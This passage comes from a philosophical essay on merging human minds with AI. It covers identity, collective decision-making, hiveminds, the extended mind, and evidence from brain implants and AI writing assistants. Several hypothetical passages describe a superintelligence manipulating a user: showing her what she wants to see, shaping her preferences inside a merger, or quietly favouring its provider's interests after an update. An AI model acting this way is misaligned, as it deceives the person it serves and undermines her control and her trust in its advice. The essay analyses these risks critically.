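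If Parfit is right, Hanne can ask how much of her will continue and whether she would welcome the rest of the merged mind, instead of asking whether she will survive. A private extension does well by both measures. Absorption might preserve all her memories and still produce a mind she wouldn't welcome, because she can't know in advance what a superintelligence will care about. A trial fusion would help her less than it would help Albert, since the superintelligence might predict what she wanted to see and show her that.

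Parfit's view also weakens the case for merging to become immortal. He argues that people can rationally care less about a later self to whom they are less connected. If Hanne will share only 9% of her present memories, aims and traits with the being that exists in twenty years, giving that being a thousand more years of life benefits her less than it seems to. On his view, she would still have a duty not to expose that being to risks that she had no right to impose on a stranger. His example is a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares about the illness he may suffer in fifty years. The boy's future self, like future generations, has no vote and cannot defend itself, so Parfit thinks the boy is acting wrongly as well as imprudently.

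Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make companies disclose the dispute over identity, as drug makers disclose medical risks. A customer might meet a counsellor before choosing a radical enhancement, as patients do before some genetic tests.

Customers could not settle the dispute by asking people who had already merged, because even a new person with Hanne's memories would sincerely insist that she had survived. Chalmers expects most people to come to accept gradual uploading once they see friends and relatives go through it and seem unchanged. Competition might also change opinion. Sotala and Valpola suggest that uploaded minds willing to join with others could outcompete those that refuse, until much of humanity no longer cared about personal identity. Their success would not show that this indifference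 was justified.

The right choice also depends on what Hanne would lose by refusing. Schneider told Horgan that she would prefer slow biological enhancements, which would change her abilities gradually without damaging her brain. She also said that if a brain tumour would kill her within a month, she might accept some chips and hope to get lucky. Hanne is in good health, so if the pessimists are right, she could lose several decades of life by merging.

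## Who makes the decisions inside a joined mind

A person could survive a merger, with their own experiences and memories, and still have no say in what the merged system did. People govern themselves only if their judgement affects what happens. Some advocates of merging argue that people would keep this power even in a tight merger, because the larger mind would need them to choose freely.

### The analogy with cells

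In their manifesto for Principia Cybernetica, Turchin and Joslyn argued that without integration, humanity would stop developing and eventually perish. But integration that suppressed individual creativity, as totalitarian states do, would lead to the same dead end, because that creativity drives development. They called the contradiction "real, but not insoluble", because evolution had already solved it at other levels. Cells that joined to form bodies kept metabolising and dividing, and the life of the body arises from those activities. Turchin and Joslyn regarded the creative act of free will as the human equivalent of those activities. A super-being would have to leave people's creative free will intact, because its abilities would come from it.

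A body preserves its cells' functions where they serve the body and often stops them where they don't. Most human nerve cells never divide again once they mature, and red blood cells lose the ability to divide when they lose their nucleus. In an embryo, the cells between the future fingers die so that the fingers can separate. The immune system kills virus-infected cells, and a cell that divides without restraint can start a tumour. If people were to a super-being what cells are to a body, some would keep their free will, others would lose it as they specialised, and the super-being would destroy those who misused theirs.

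Cells also cooperate for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell that leaves no lasting descendants still helps to pass on its genes through the egg or sperm. Hanne and a superintelligence would share no such inheritance.

Turchin and Joslyn hold that a will controls a system when its choices constrain the system's freedom, and that integration creates a new level of control. A super-being that controlled its members would therefore limit their freedom by definition. Turchin and Joslyn could reply that a limit can leave plenty of freedom, as traffic rules leave drivers free to choose where to go. The analogy shows that parts can keep working in their own way inside a whole, but not that people would keep control of the decisions they care about.

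### Why a collective might want its members to choose

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism* (2000), Heylighen argues that a collective has a reason to keep its members free, because a Borg-like collective, in which everyone thinks and acts alike, would be very inefficient. He relies on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states something can be in or actions it can take. According to the law, a system can keep an outcome steady only if its responses are at least as varied as the disturbances it must counteract.

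Suppose that 12 different problems can strike Hanne's orchard, among them frost, drought and fungus, and that any one treatment has a different result for each problem. Ashby's law then sets a minimum for the number of different outcomes:

outcomes ≥ problems ÷ treatments

With 4 treatments, Hanne will face at least 3 different outcomes however well she chooses, and only one of them can be the healthy crop she wants. She needs 12 treatments to be sure of a healthy crop every time.

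Heylighen infers that a collective should let its members make their own decisions and develop different strategies, because their differences give it more ways to respond. He notes that an ant colony finds food most efficiently if individual ants regularly leave existing trails and make new ones. Soviet planners, by contrast, issued commands from the top with little feedback about the effects, and could not work out how many left shoes people needed. Heylighen also expects global integration to make organisations more dependent on each other, which would make it harder for any one to dominate.

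These examples support the claim that a collective needs variety and feedback, but its members can provide both without choosing freely. A single planner with 12 treatments satisfies Ashby's law as well as 12 growers with one treatment each. An ant that leaves the trail because of an inherited rule adds variety without deciding anything. A superintelligence could produce variety by running a thousand copies of itself with different assumptions and testing their plans in simulation. It could also put sensors on every tree to get the feedback that the Soviet planners lacked.

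The law also requires only enough variety to deal with the problems that arise. If 12 treatments deal with every problem, a thirteenth adds nothing, and members who pursue conflicting aims may create new problems for the whole. Dependence also protects people only if it is mutual. Heylighen's argument is persuasive for the societies he was writing about, in which people do the thinking. Inside a joined mind, it would be a reason to protect Hanne's freedom only while she contributed something that the superintelligence could not produce more efficiently without her.

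### What the human part would add

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that people would have much to contribute to a joined mind. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he predicts that humans and AI will not merge "by default". He argues that people have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could already implant a sword in someone's arm, and that brains are much harder to work with than arms. In his view, a device that let people do sums by thought would be little better than a handheld calculator, while a real merger would involve rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still the person's own.

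Alexander's main evidence about performance comes from chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. He writes that the human now adds nothing. In other kinds of work, a person and an AI together might also do better than either alone for a while, but he expects that period to end before merging becomes possible. A few eccentric rich people might merge anyway, but they would still be behind the machines, only slightly less so than everyone else.

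The historical argument has exceptions, such as cochlear implants, which people accept because they replace a lost sense. The chess argument is harder to answer, and it undermines the hope of keeping up with AI by merging with it. If a joined system performs best when it ignores Hanne, it must either follow her decisions and fall behind its rivals or leave her with no say. Turchin and Joslyn believed that whoever makes decisions must be rewarded for them, or they will stop making them. By the same reasoning, a system that never needed Hanne's decisions would have no practical reason to reward her.

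However, Alexander's argument is strongest where everyone already agrees on what counts as success, as in chess. Both members of a chess team want to win, so only skill matters. The argument is weaker where people have to decide what they want, such as whether to spend Sunday playing chess, because a program's ability to find the best move doesn't answer that question.

### The arithmetic of deference

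An invented example shows how easily a person's judgement could stop mattering. Suppose Hanne and the system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether there will be frost on a given night. She is right 80% of the time and the system 99%. Their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong on the questions Hanne gets wrong than on the ones she gets right.

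| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanne right | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Hanne wrong | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

They disagree on 206 questions, or 20.6%, and Hanne is right on only 8 of those, just under 4%. If she always trusts herself, she gets 800 answers right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 895 on average. If she always defers, she gets 990. If Hanne cares only about getting correct answers, she should therefore always defer, but then she could stop thinking about the questions and the results would be the same.

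Hanne would do little better if her errors and the system's were not independent. The system makes only 10 mistakes, so she can correct at most 10. Even if she were right on all 10, she and the system would disagree on 210 questions, and she would be right on less than 5% of them.

Confidence would help her only if it picked out questions on which she was more reliable than the system. There may be some, such as whether her knee hurts. If she is right about that 99.9% of the time and the system is right 99% of the time, she will be right in about 91% of their disagreements. With a loose connection, she would then have good reason to overrule the system, but absorption would give it the same access to her sensations and memories as she had, and her advantage would disappear.

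Hanne's opinion could still help find the system's mistakes. If experts carefully reviewed every disagreement, they could catch 8 of the system's 10 mistakes, so her judgement would affect some outcomes even though she was usually wrong. But a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors would help them catch more. The two systems would disagree on about 20 questions, and reviewing those would expose nearly all of the first system's mistakes. As with requisite variety, an independent opinion is valuable, but it doesn't have to come from a person.

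### Questions about what a person values

Whether Hanne should sell the orchard depends partly on facts about frost and prices, and she would do well to defer to the system about those. But it also depends on how much the place matters to her, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for the system to be right about that 99% of the time.

It might mean that the system predicts how satisfied she will be. People often misjudge what will make them happy, and a system that had studied thousands of similar families might foresee Hanne's regrets better than she could. If satisfaction is all she wants, the same arithmetic applies and she should let the system decide. The same is true if some moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, since a superintelligence might know more of those answers. So a person isn't necessarily the best judge of a question just because it concerns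 values.

Some decisions, though, create something instead of discovering it. If Hanne forgives her brother or promises to keep the orchard for another ten years, the forgiveness or promise does not exist until she decides. The system might predict with near certainty that she will forgive him, but that prediction would not be forgiveness. If she also cares about making up her own mind, she loses something by letting the system decide, even when it chooses well, and she could reasonably accept some worse outcomes to keep the decision.

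In a tight merger, the system could also make its own predictions come true. Suppose it predicts that Hanne will want to sell, and the link lets its activity influence hers before she has formed a view. She may come to want to sell because of the prediction. The system would have an excellent record of predicting what she wanted, but this would not show that it understood what she cared about.

*When Two Become One*, by the ethicists Hazem Zohny and Julian Savulescu, gives the example of Sarah and her partner, who use devices that can stimulate each other's brains. Whenever Sarah starts to question their relationship, he secretly stimulates regions of her brain that affect emotion and decision-making. She feels more attached to him and takes this for a natural change of heart. Zohny and Savulescu point out that the law could require such devices to show users exactly what they are doing,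 which might make this abuse easier to prove than abuse in an ordinary relationship. Such a record would help Hanne too, but only if she could understand it. A superintelligence might influence her through millions of small signals, none of which looked suspicious by itself.

Zohny and Savulescu also use voluntary control over what people share as a measure of how far they have merged, and suggest that a more complete merger may require people to have less of this control. If so, it would be hard to merge fully and keep full control over sharing. But control over sharing is different from control over decisions. Hanne could let the system see all her thoughts and still have a veto over the sale of the orchard, provided the system did not also shape how she used it.

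It may even be unclear whose decision should count. Zohny and Savulescu imagine two people who live as one merged mind but return to their original selves for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants to take antidepressants, but one or both of the original people object. Zohny and Savulescu treat this as a conflict between three parties, each with a claim to decide, and don't say who should win. The simple rule of giving the decision to whoever exists for most of the week would let the merged mind overrule the people who created it on every question, including whether they could have more time apart.

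### What brain implants do to people's sense of control

Nobody can yet study decisions inside a merged mind, but some people already live with devices that act on their brains. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to part of the brain, often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The pulses, which clinicians can adjust, may also affect nearby circuits involved in emotion, motivation and self-restraint, so a treatment for movement could change what a patient wants.

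*Becoming more oneself?*, a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes earlier research by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months after. The patients had become more impulsive and were less likely to persist when tired or frustrated. Close relatives also thought the patients had become less likely to consider the consequences before acting, but the patients themselves reported no change in this.

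Interviews suggest that people can experience a change of character in opposite ways. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* discusses a study in which Gilbert and colleagues found two kinds of self-estrangement in Parkinson's patients who had received deep brain stimulation. Some felt powerless and felt that their self had deteriorated. Others felt that the treatment had restored important parts of who they had been before the disease.

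*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before their depression, though they still felt far from the person they wanted to be. A device can evidently change how people feel and behave while making them feel more like themselves.

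Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that stable traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, change after treatment. Patients fairly consistently reported progress towards their goals in work, leisure and relationships. But most of the studies were so small that they could detect only the strongest effects, and there had been only one randomised trial.

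It is also hard to tell what caused a change. Parkinson's disease can make people anxious, depressed or apathetic, and the drugs for it can lead to compulsive gambling. Successful stimulation often lets doctors reduce those drugs, but the reduction may also cause apathy. A patient who loses interest in his hobbies after surgery may be reacting to the stimulation, the lower dose or the progress of the disease.

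Much of the argument about identity rests on very little data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 publications. Of these, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries or similar texts, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 presented original quantitative data. Small interview studies can show that a change occurs, but not how often. If a change affected one patient in twenty, about three-quarters of six-patient studies would include no cases. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of personality (*Deep Brain Stimulation*, 2025), so one team may count a change that another ignores.

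Researchers running larger studies would still have to decide whose account to believe. *Losing Meaning* reports that some patients insist they have not changed at all, though their families and caregivers disagree, and that others believe they have regained a former, more energetic self. Relatives may notice something the patient can't, or they may have grown used to how the patient was while ill. Most of the research Wilt and colleagues reviewed relied on patients' own reports. If people can lose forethought without noticing, those studies will have missed some of the changes.

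Users of brain-computer interfaces can also come to treat a machine's actions as their own. *Consent in flux* (2026) describes interviews that Kögel and colleagues held with nine users. One woman said that by about the second day of training, a robotic arm had become her arm, and she began to say that she, not the arm, had moved. When a device made an error, users tended to blame themselves for not concentrating. But *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of research on users' experiences, mentions work by Şahinol in which some users were unsure how to make sense of what the interface did.

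Treating a robotic arm as one's own does little harm, because the user has chosen what to reach for and can see whether the arm gets there. In a merger, the same habit could hide a loss of control. If the system began to favour selling the orchard, Hanne might experience the preference as hers, defend it to her brother and blame herself if the sale went badly. Her feeling of being in control would then be poor evidence that she was. A better test would be whether the system would have acted differently if she had judged differently. She fails that test in the example of constant deference.

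These studies have limited relevance to a superintelligence, because none of the devices has aims of its own. A stimulator delivers the pulses a clinician has chosen, and a robotic arm is designed to move where its user intends. The studies show that technology can change people's motives and their sense of who is acting without their noticing, but they can't show whether a person could avoid being dominated by a partner that made plans.

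### The case for a hivemind

The legal scholar John Danaher and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020) that losing individual control might not be as bad as it sounds. In their broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally, as couples and companies arguably do. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the collective and have no moral value of their own. A group can unite rationally, by sharing beliefs, desires and deliberation, or in experience, by seeing and feeling the same things, and both kinds of unity come in degrees. Danaher and Petersen concentrate on the narrow sense. They imagine that a collective like Star Trek's Borg visits Earth but lets each person choose whether to join.

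Danaher and Petersen begin by arguing that people should keep an open mind. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture and thought that women should not have the same rights as men. Moral views have changed so much since then that present ones may be mistaken too, including the belief that individuals matter most. Danaher and Petersen describe this belief as fairly recent and mainly Western, and point out that Buddhism denies the self as Western individualists understand it.

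Danaher and Petersen also think people are already drifting towards hiveminds. Many people share their thoughts and photographs of what they have seen, and Danaher and Petersen expect them to welcome technology that goes further, such as a link that lets a grandmother watch through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps. Each change could be reasonable by the standards of the time, even if the changes eventually led somewhere very different.

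The history of morality supports this argument less than it seems to. Ending slavery and legal torture and extending rights to women all gave individuals more protection. If those changes were progress, they count in favour of individualism. A series of reasonable steps can also lead to a bad result, especially if each step changes the standards people use to judge the next. Danaher and Petersen accept that openness doesn't make a hivemind desirable, and go on to describe four goods that a hivemind could provide.

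One reason to join minds is intimacy. Even lovers can't fully enter each other's minds, and sharing experiences would remove that barrier. One objection is that intimacy requires two separate people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a looser hivemind could remain distinct, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy rules out going further. But if the members dissolved completely, no separate people would remain to be close to each other. Intimacy is therefore a better reason for a link that keeps some levels of the mind private than for absorption.

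A hivemind might also solve problems better. Large teams already produce scientific papers that no single member fully understands, and it matters more that someone finds a cure for cancer than who finds it. This is a good reason for people to cooperate closely, but a weaker reason to merge with a superintelligence, which might find the cure sooner without them, just as chess programs now play better without grandmasters' help.

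Danaher and Petersen's most ambitious claim is that a hivemind would make people more moral. Individualism encourages people to favour themselves, and some Buddhists blame attachment to the self for greed, pride and jealousy. Parfit wrote that he had felt imprisoned in a glass tunnel until he stopped believing that his identity depended on some deep fact. If everyone belonged to one mind, nobody could favour themselves over another member. But altruism is concern for others, and a mind that looks after its own parts is only looking after itself. It could still be ruthless to anyone outside it.

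The remaining good is meaning. According to most secular theories, satisfying experiences, valuable achievements or both make life meaningful, and a collective could have these too. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought people find meaning by going beyond their own limits and connecting with something larger, which a hivemind would offer in an extreme form. A collective might also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders, but none of this would benefit Hanne unless she survived in it.

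Danaher had been less favourable in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he wrote that he found "nothing attractive" in submerging individuals in a collective mind, though he allowed that this might be an irrational prejudice. He defined a society as more Borg-like the more it reduces individual diversity and autonomy by absorbing people into a greater whole, and noted that every society does this to some extent. The later paper reverses this view less than its title suggests, because it presents a hivemind as one of several desirable futures, not necessarily the best.

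The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people have to be unified agents because each person has one body and many conflicting motives, and has to settle on a single plan in order to act. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology might remove this constraint. They also cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he experiences himself as a succession of brief selves. Strawson's experience doesn't answer Korsgaard's argument, though, since even a brief self has to choose what to do next.

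A hivemind could arguably be a single, larger individual, with much of what people value about individuality, but it would need a single plan. If a member named Hanne wanted to keep the orchard and the rest of the collective wanted to sell it, one side would have to give way. Hanne would not be governing herself, even though the collective would be.

Another objection is that communist and nationalist regimes also put the group before the individual, and millions of people died as a result. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes had other aims and lacked the technology to unite minds, and insist that nobody should be forced to join. Critics might respond that nobody can validly agree to give up self-government for good, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen think the cases differ because slaves keep their sense of individuality but lose their freedom,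 while people who joined a hivemind would either remain individual enough to be free to withdraw or dissolve completely, which would be more like voluntary euthanasia. Danaher and Petersen advise people to try moderate forms of hivemind first.

Someone could remain an individual after merging but be unable to withdraw or influence anything. Zohny and Savulescu warn that a merger could leave one person "locked out" while another mind dominated what the pair said and did. She would have her own experiences and wishes but no freedom, which is what Danaher and Petersen find tragic about slavery. The danger would be greater than in a merger with another person, because a superintelligence would need her help less. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect, since she could not complain if the system controlled everything she said.

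## Using a superintelligence without joining it

Hanne could avoid having a machine speak in her place by staying separate from it and only asking for its help, as she did at first with her accounts. But a system that exchanges only text with people can still influence what they think, so how its designers arrange the exchange matters a great deal.

### Six design choices

A system that speaks only when asked protects self-government, because Hanne chooses what to bring to it and can form her own view first. Bashkansky's imagined agent lacks this protection, since a passing thought is enough to set it working. The protection can also fail even if the system speaks only when asked. If Hanne once asks it to warn her of any threat to the orchard, it might start with frost and go on to a buyer who is losing interest, and it would then be choosing what she worries about each morning.

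Limits on what the system may read also protect self-government, since a system that knew Hanne's fears could use them to steer her. It is unclear how much knowing them would help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two findings. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalisation had only small effects. The limits may fail because a superintelligence could infer what it isn't allowed to read. Hanne never typed her father's words, but the system might notice that she has written about her brother more guardedly since their father died, and guess what he said.

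Hanne can doubt a system that can only answer her questions. If it could also write to her memory, a false record of frost would feel like something she had seen. Forbidding it to write to her memory protects her self-government and, on theories that explain survival by memory, her survival. It also keeps her experience separate, because the machine reaches her only through her senses. This protection weakens over time, because people often remember a claim after forgetting who made it, so by autumn she could accept as fact an answer she doubted in March.

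The records of Hanne's exchanges could sit on a computer in her kitchen or on the provider's servers. Keeping them at home protects her links to her past, because no company can edit or delete them there. However, a fire could destroy them, and the provider may have kept a copy. If the provider holds the only copy, she needs some protection in law or custom. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) bases such protection on cognitive liberty, a person's right to control their own thinking. On this view, anyone who disrupts a system that someone is using to reason needs a justification proportionate to what the disruption cuts off, whether or not the system counts as part of that person's mind.

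A system that serves only Hanne can protect her distinctive character by adapting to the way she thinks. *PersonaMail* (2026), for example, presents an email tool that learns one person's preferences, in response to evidence that shared models make individual writing styles more alike. But a private assistant may also flatter its owner. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, explains that users tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, so training on their feedback can turn chatbots into echo chambers. Private assistants may also be copies of one model and give everybody similar suggestions. Using several different assistants might expose writers to more ideas but also distract them more. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) sets out an experiment that compares one general assistant with a pair of specialised ones.

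Control over the system's goals matters most for self-government, because a change of goals could undo every other safeguard. *Instrumental succession* argues that humans and AI are already merging, and that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms through commercial and technical decisions. Hanne's assistant might serve her well for ten years and then, after an update, begin to favour buyers who pay its provider. Letting only Hanne change its goals would prevent this, but she might change them by mistake, or because the system had persuaded her to. Designers could also require an outside inspector to approve any change, but this would help only if the inspector could tell what the change would do.

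### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Even if every safeguard holds, some philosophers would say the system could still become part of Hanne's mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a piece of information is a belief because of the role it plays, and that it can play that role from outside the head. In the paper's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. A twin with the same brain as Otto, but with "51st Street" in his notebook, would have a different belief.

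Clark and Chalmers don't think slow access matters. They imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a low-bandwidth link to the rest of her brain, and say she has ordinary beliefs as long as she can retrieve them easily. Sandberg's figures for joining two brains therefore don't apply to this kind of joining, and a tool could become part of someone's mind even if they got information from it only as fast as they can read.

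Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They aren't sure past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing, but they consider the other features crucial. They expected the Internet to fail the conditions unless someone was unusually trusting and reliant on computers. Reliance has grown since then. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. If Hanne consulted a superintelligence about everything and always believed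 it, only past endorsement would be missing, because the system would compose answers she had never seen before.

Clark and Chalmers think that if beliefs can extend beyond the skull, the self does too. They regard Otto as a system made up of a man and his notebook, and suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. This need not threaten Otto's individuality, since the man and the notebook together are still one person. A resource that thinks for itself is a harder case. Clark and Chalmers allow that one member of a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence always had Hanne within reach and relied on her to smell whether pears were ripe, she might count as part of its mind.

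*Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes that a machine's thinking could extend into people. This challenges Clark's later writing, which treats the human organism as the core of any extended thinking. Schneider similarly argues that people become nodes in a "global brain" when they both send information to a highly intelligent network and respond to it, even if only through a handheld device. But exchanging signals with a system is a weak form of membership, since a driver also responds to traffic and contributes to it while keeping her own destination.

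Many philosophers deny that using a resource makes it part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa objected in 2001 that being coupled to a process differs from being made of it. A violinist needs a violin to play a concerto, but we don't conclude that the violin is part of the violinist. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of embedded cognition accept that people depend heavily on outside tools but deny that the tools are parts of their minds. Clark and Chalmers answer that removing such a tool lowers a person's abilities just as removing part of the brain would, and that we would readily call the same process mental if it happened in the head. But a person also loses abilities without oxygen, which isn't part of the mind, so the loss of abilities shows only that the tool is important.

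One can accept only half of the argument. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that outside devices can do some of a person's thinking from the more disputed claim that they can contain that person's beliefs. Hanne's sums might happen partly in the machine even if she doesn't believe its forecast for May until she reads it.

*The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* argues against the condition of automatic endorsement. It describes Dotto, who always remembers names correctly but never trusts his memory of them. It seems odd to conclude that this memory is not part of his mind. If the objection succeeds, the system could be part of Hanne even if she checks every answer. Her caution would protect her judgement, but it would not show that the system is outside her mind.

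### Trust and supervision

Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook. Margondai and colleagues point out that users of language models, the systems behind chatbots, should fact-check the output because it contains mistakes stated too confidently. A language model that someone uses well is therefore "consulted, not extended". As Hanne trusts the system more completely, it better meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, but she supervises it less.

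Improving the system makes this worse. Suppose Hanne asks ten questions a day, checks every answer and always recognises an error. If the system is wrong once in 100 answers, she finds a mistake about every ten days. If it is wrong once in 100,000, she finds one about every 27 years. She will probably stop checking long before then, which would be reasonable given the evidence she has. But if an update later changed the system's goals, she would no longer be checking its answers.

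Otto could check and correct his notebook every Sunday and trust it for the rest of the week, because the entries stay as he left them. Hanne may not be able to do the same with a superintelligence. It would compose each answer afresh, so last Sunday's check would give her less reason to trust today's answer. Some current systems are more like the notebook. According to Margondai and colleagues, Clark, with Smart and Clowes, argued in 2025 that language models that look up stored documents before answering resemble the extended mind in structure. Hanne could inspect those documents, but it would be harder to check how the system interpreted them.

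Clark also applied the extended mind to generative AI on his own in 2025, introducing the idea of "extended cognitive hygiene". *Doom Researching* (2026) describes this as a set of critical practices for making sure that the thinking people hand over improves their own thinking rather than degrades it. *Doom Researching* distinguishes using AI to find a reference or convert a unit, which leaves judgement with the person, from using it to decide which questions matter and what to conclude. The distinction is useful, but people can move from the first use to the second without meaning to. Hanne might start by asking for last year's frost dates and later ask the AI to decide which questions she should be asking.

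Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI should count as a working part of a person's own thinking. They believe that constraining AI from outside isn't enough to make it safe, because it already shapes what people notice and how they see their choices. They build on a proposal called System 0, in which AI sorts and filters information before a person consciously considers it. They propose co-regulation, in which people would set goals and judge values, AI would find patterns and draw inferences, and each would constrain the other. They see the main danger as "unstructured delegation", where people hand over judgement without agreeing what to keep.

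They sensibly advise that systems should show where information came from, indicate uncertainty, let users compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. These measures support what psychologists call source monitoring, the ability to keep track of who said what. But the advice fits poorly with the paper's title, because each measure interrupts automatic endorsement and so, by Clark and Chalmers's conditions, makes AI less a part of the self.

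Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its main concepts are hard to measure. One measure they suggest is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, meaning how much knowing one tells an observer about the other. This quantity is the same in both directions:

I(person; AI) = I(AI; person)

If Hanne and the system make the same choice 100 times, the score is equally high whether she copied its choices or it learned to predict hers. The other proposal, to compare her decisions with the system's suggestions under matched conditions, could be more revealing. If she sometimes decided before seeing a suggestion and sometimes after, the difference between those decisions would show how much the suggestions influenced her.

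### Sameness in writing and ideas

Even a text-only connection might weaken a person's distinctive character, a part of individuality that experiments on writing test. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) calls writing with AI "midtended" because it falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside processes. The writer approves each sentence but may not have intended it before it appeared.

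Several controlled studies found that people's work becomes more alike when they use a language model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises three of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less between authors who wrote with a model. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. Anderson and colleagues found that people who generated ideas with a model also produced more similar ones, although each user felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that language models preserved the core content but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

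Each writer may therefore gain while the group loses diversity, but a newer experiment shows that this depends on how people use the tool. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered study (the researchers recorded their plan in advance) in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors. They worked alone, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. AI ideas raised individual writers' ratings but reduced the group's diversity, except among non-native speakers who worked on ideas in their first language, for whom both ratings and diversity improved. The researchers also had three families of models imitate the participants based on their real backgrounds, and every imitated group was less diverse than every human one.

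Some of the evidence is more about machines than about the people who use them. In an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most such comparisons are between purely human and purely artificial texts, so they reveal little about a student who edits a draft. Similar texts also don't prove that their authors have become similar. A hundred growers might send the same letter to the bank and disagree about everything else. The loss of individuality would be more serious if people came to think alike even when they wrote without help, and measuring texts written with AI can't show whether they do.

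### Opinions that suggestions can shift

Writing assistants can also influence what people believe. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which biased autocomplete changed what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported, and examines how this might happen. Its participants wrote with an assistant that suggested text in favour of one side. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, and its findings apply mainly to assistants that favour one side.

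Suppose Hanne would agree with three reasons to sell the orchard and three reasons to keep it. If the assistant offers only reasons to sell, she can reject any she finds false and still write a letter that argues entirely for selling, in which she recognises each sentence as her own view. Approving each sentence therefore protects her less than it seems to, because it doesn't help her notice what the assistant left out. The rule that she starts every exchange helps only if she thinks of her own reasons before she asks.

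### Mental effort and recall

People who hand over their thinking may lose the ability to do it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from Kosmyna and colleagues, who in 2025 recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Connectivity between brain areas was weaker in people who had more outside help. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who used the language model (83%) could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

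Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think these results should be read more cautiously. They calculate that a study like this would need about 159 participants for adequate statistical power. Only 18 returned for the last session, in which people switched between using AI and writing unaided. The preprint contradicts itself about which group then quoted more accurately, and the original researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many comparisons. Quoting one sentence is also a poor test of whether someone understood an argument, and the search-engine group quoted as well as the group without help. Differences in attention or motivation could explain much of the rest.

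Other findings support this but can't establish causes. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 uses of generative AI, and those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the workers described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". People may put in less effort because they trust the tool, or they may trust it most on tasks that need little effort anyway.

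A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues comes closer to measuring lost skill. It found that after clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. Margondai and colleagues list the objections: the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same kind of assistance, which makes it harder to see how doctors came to depend on it.

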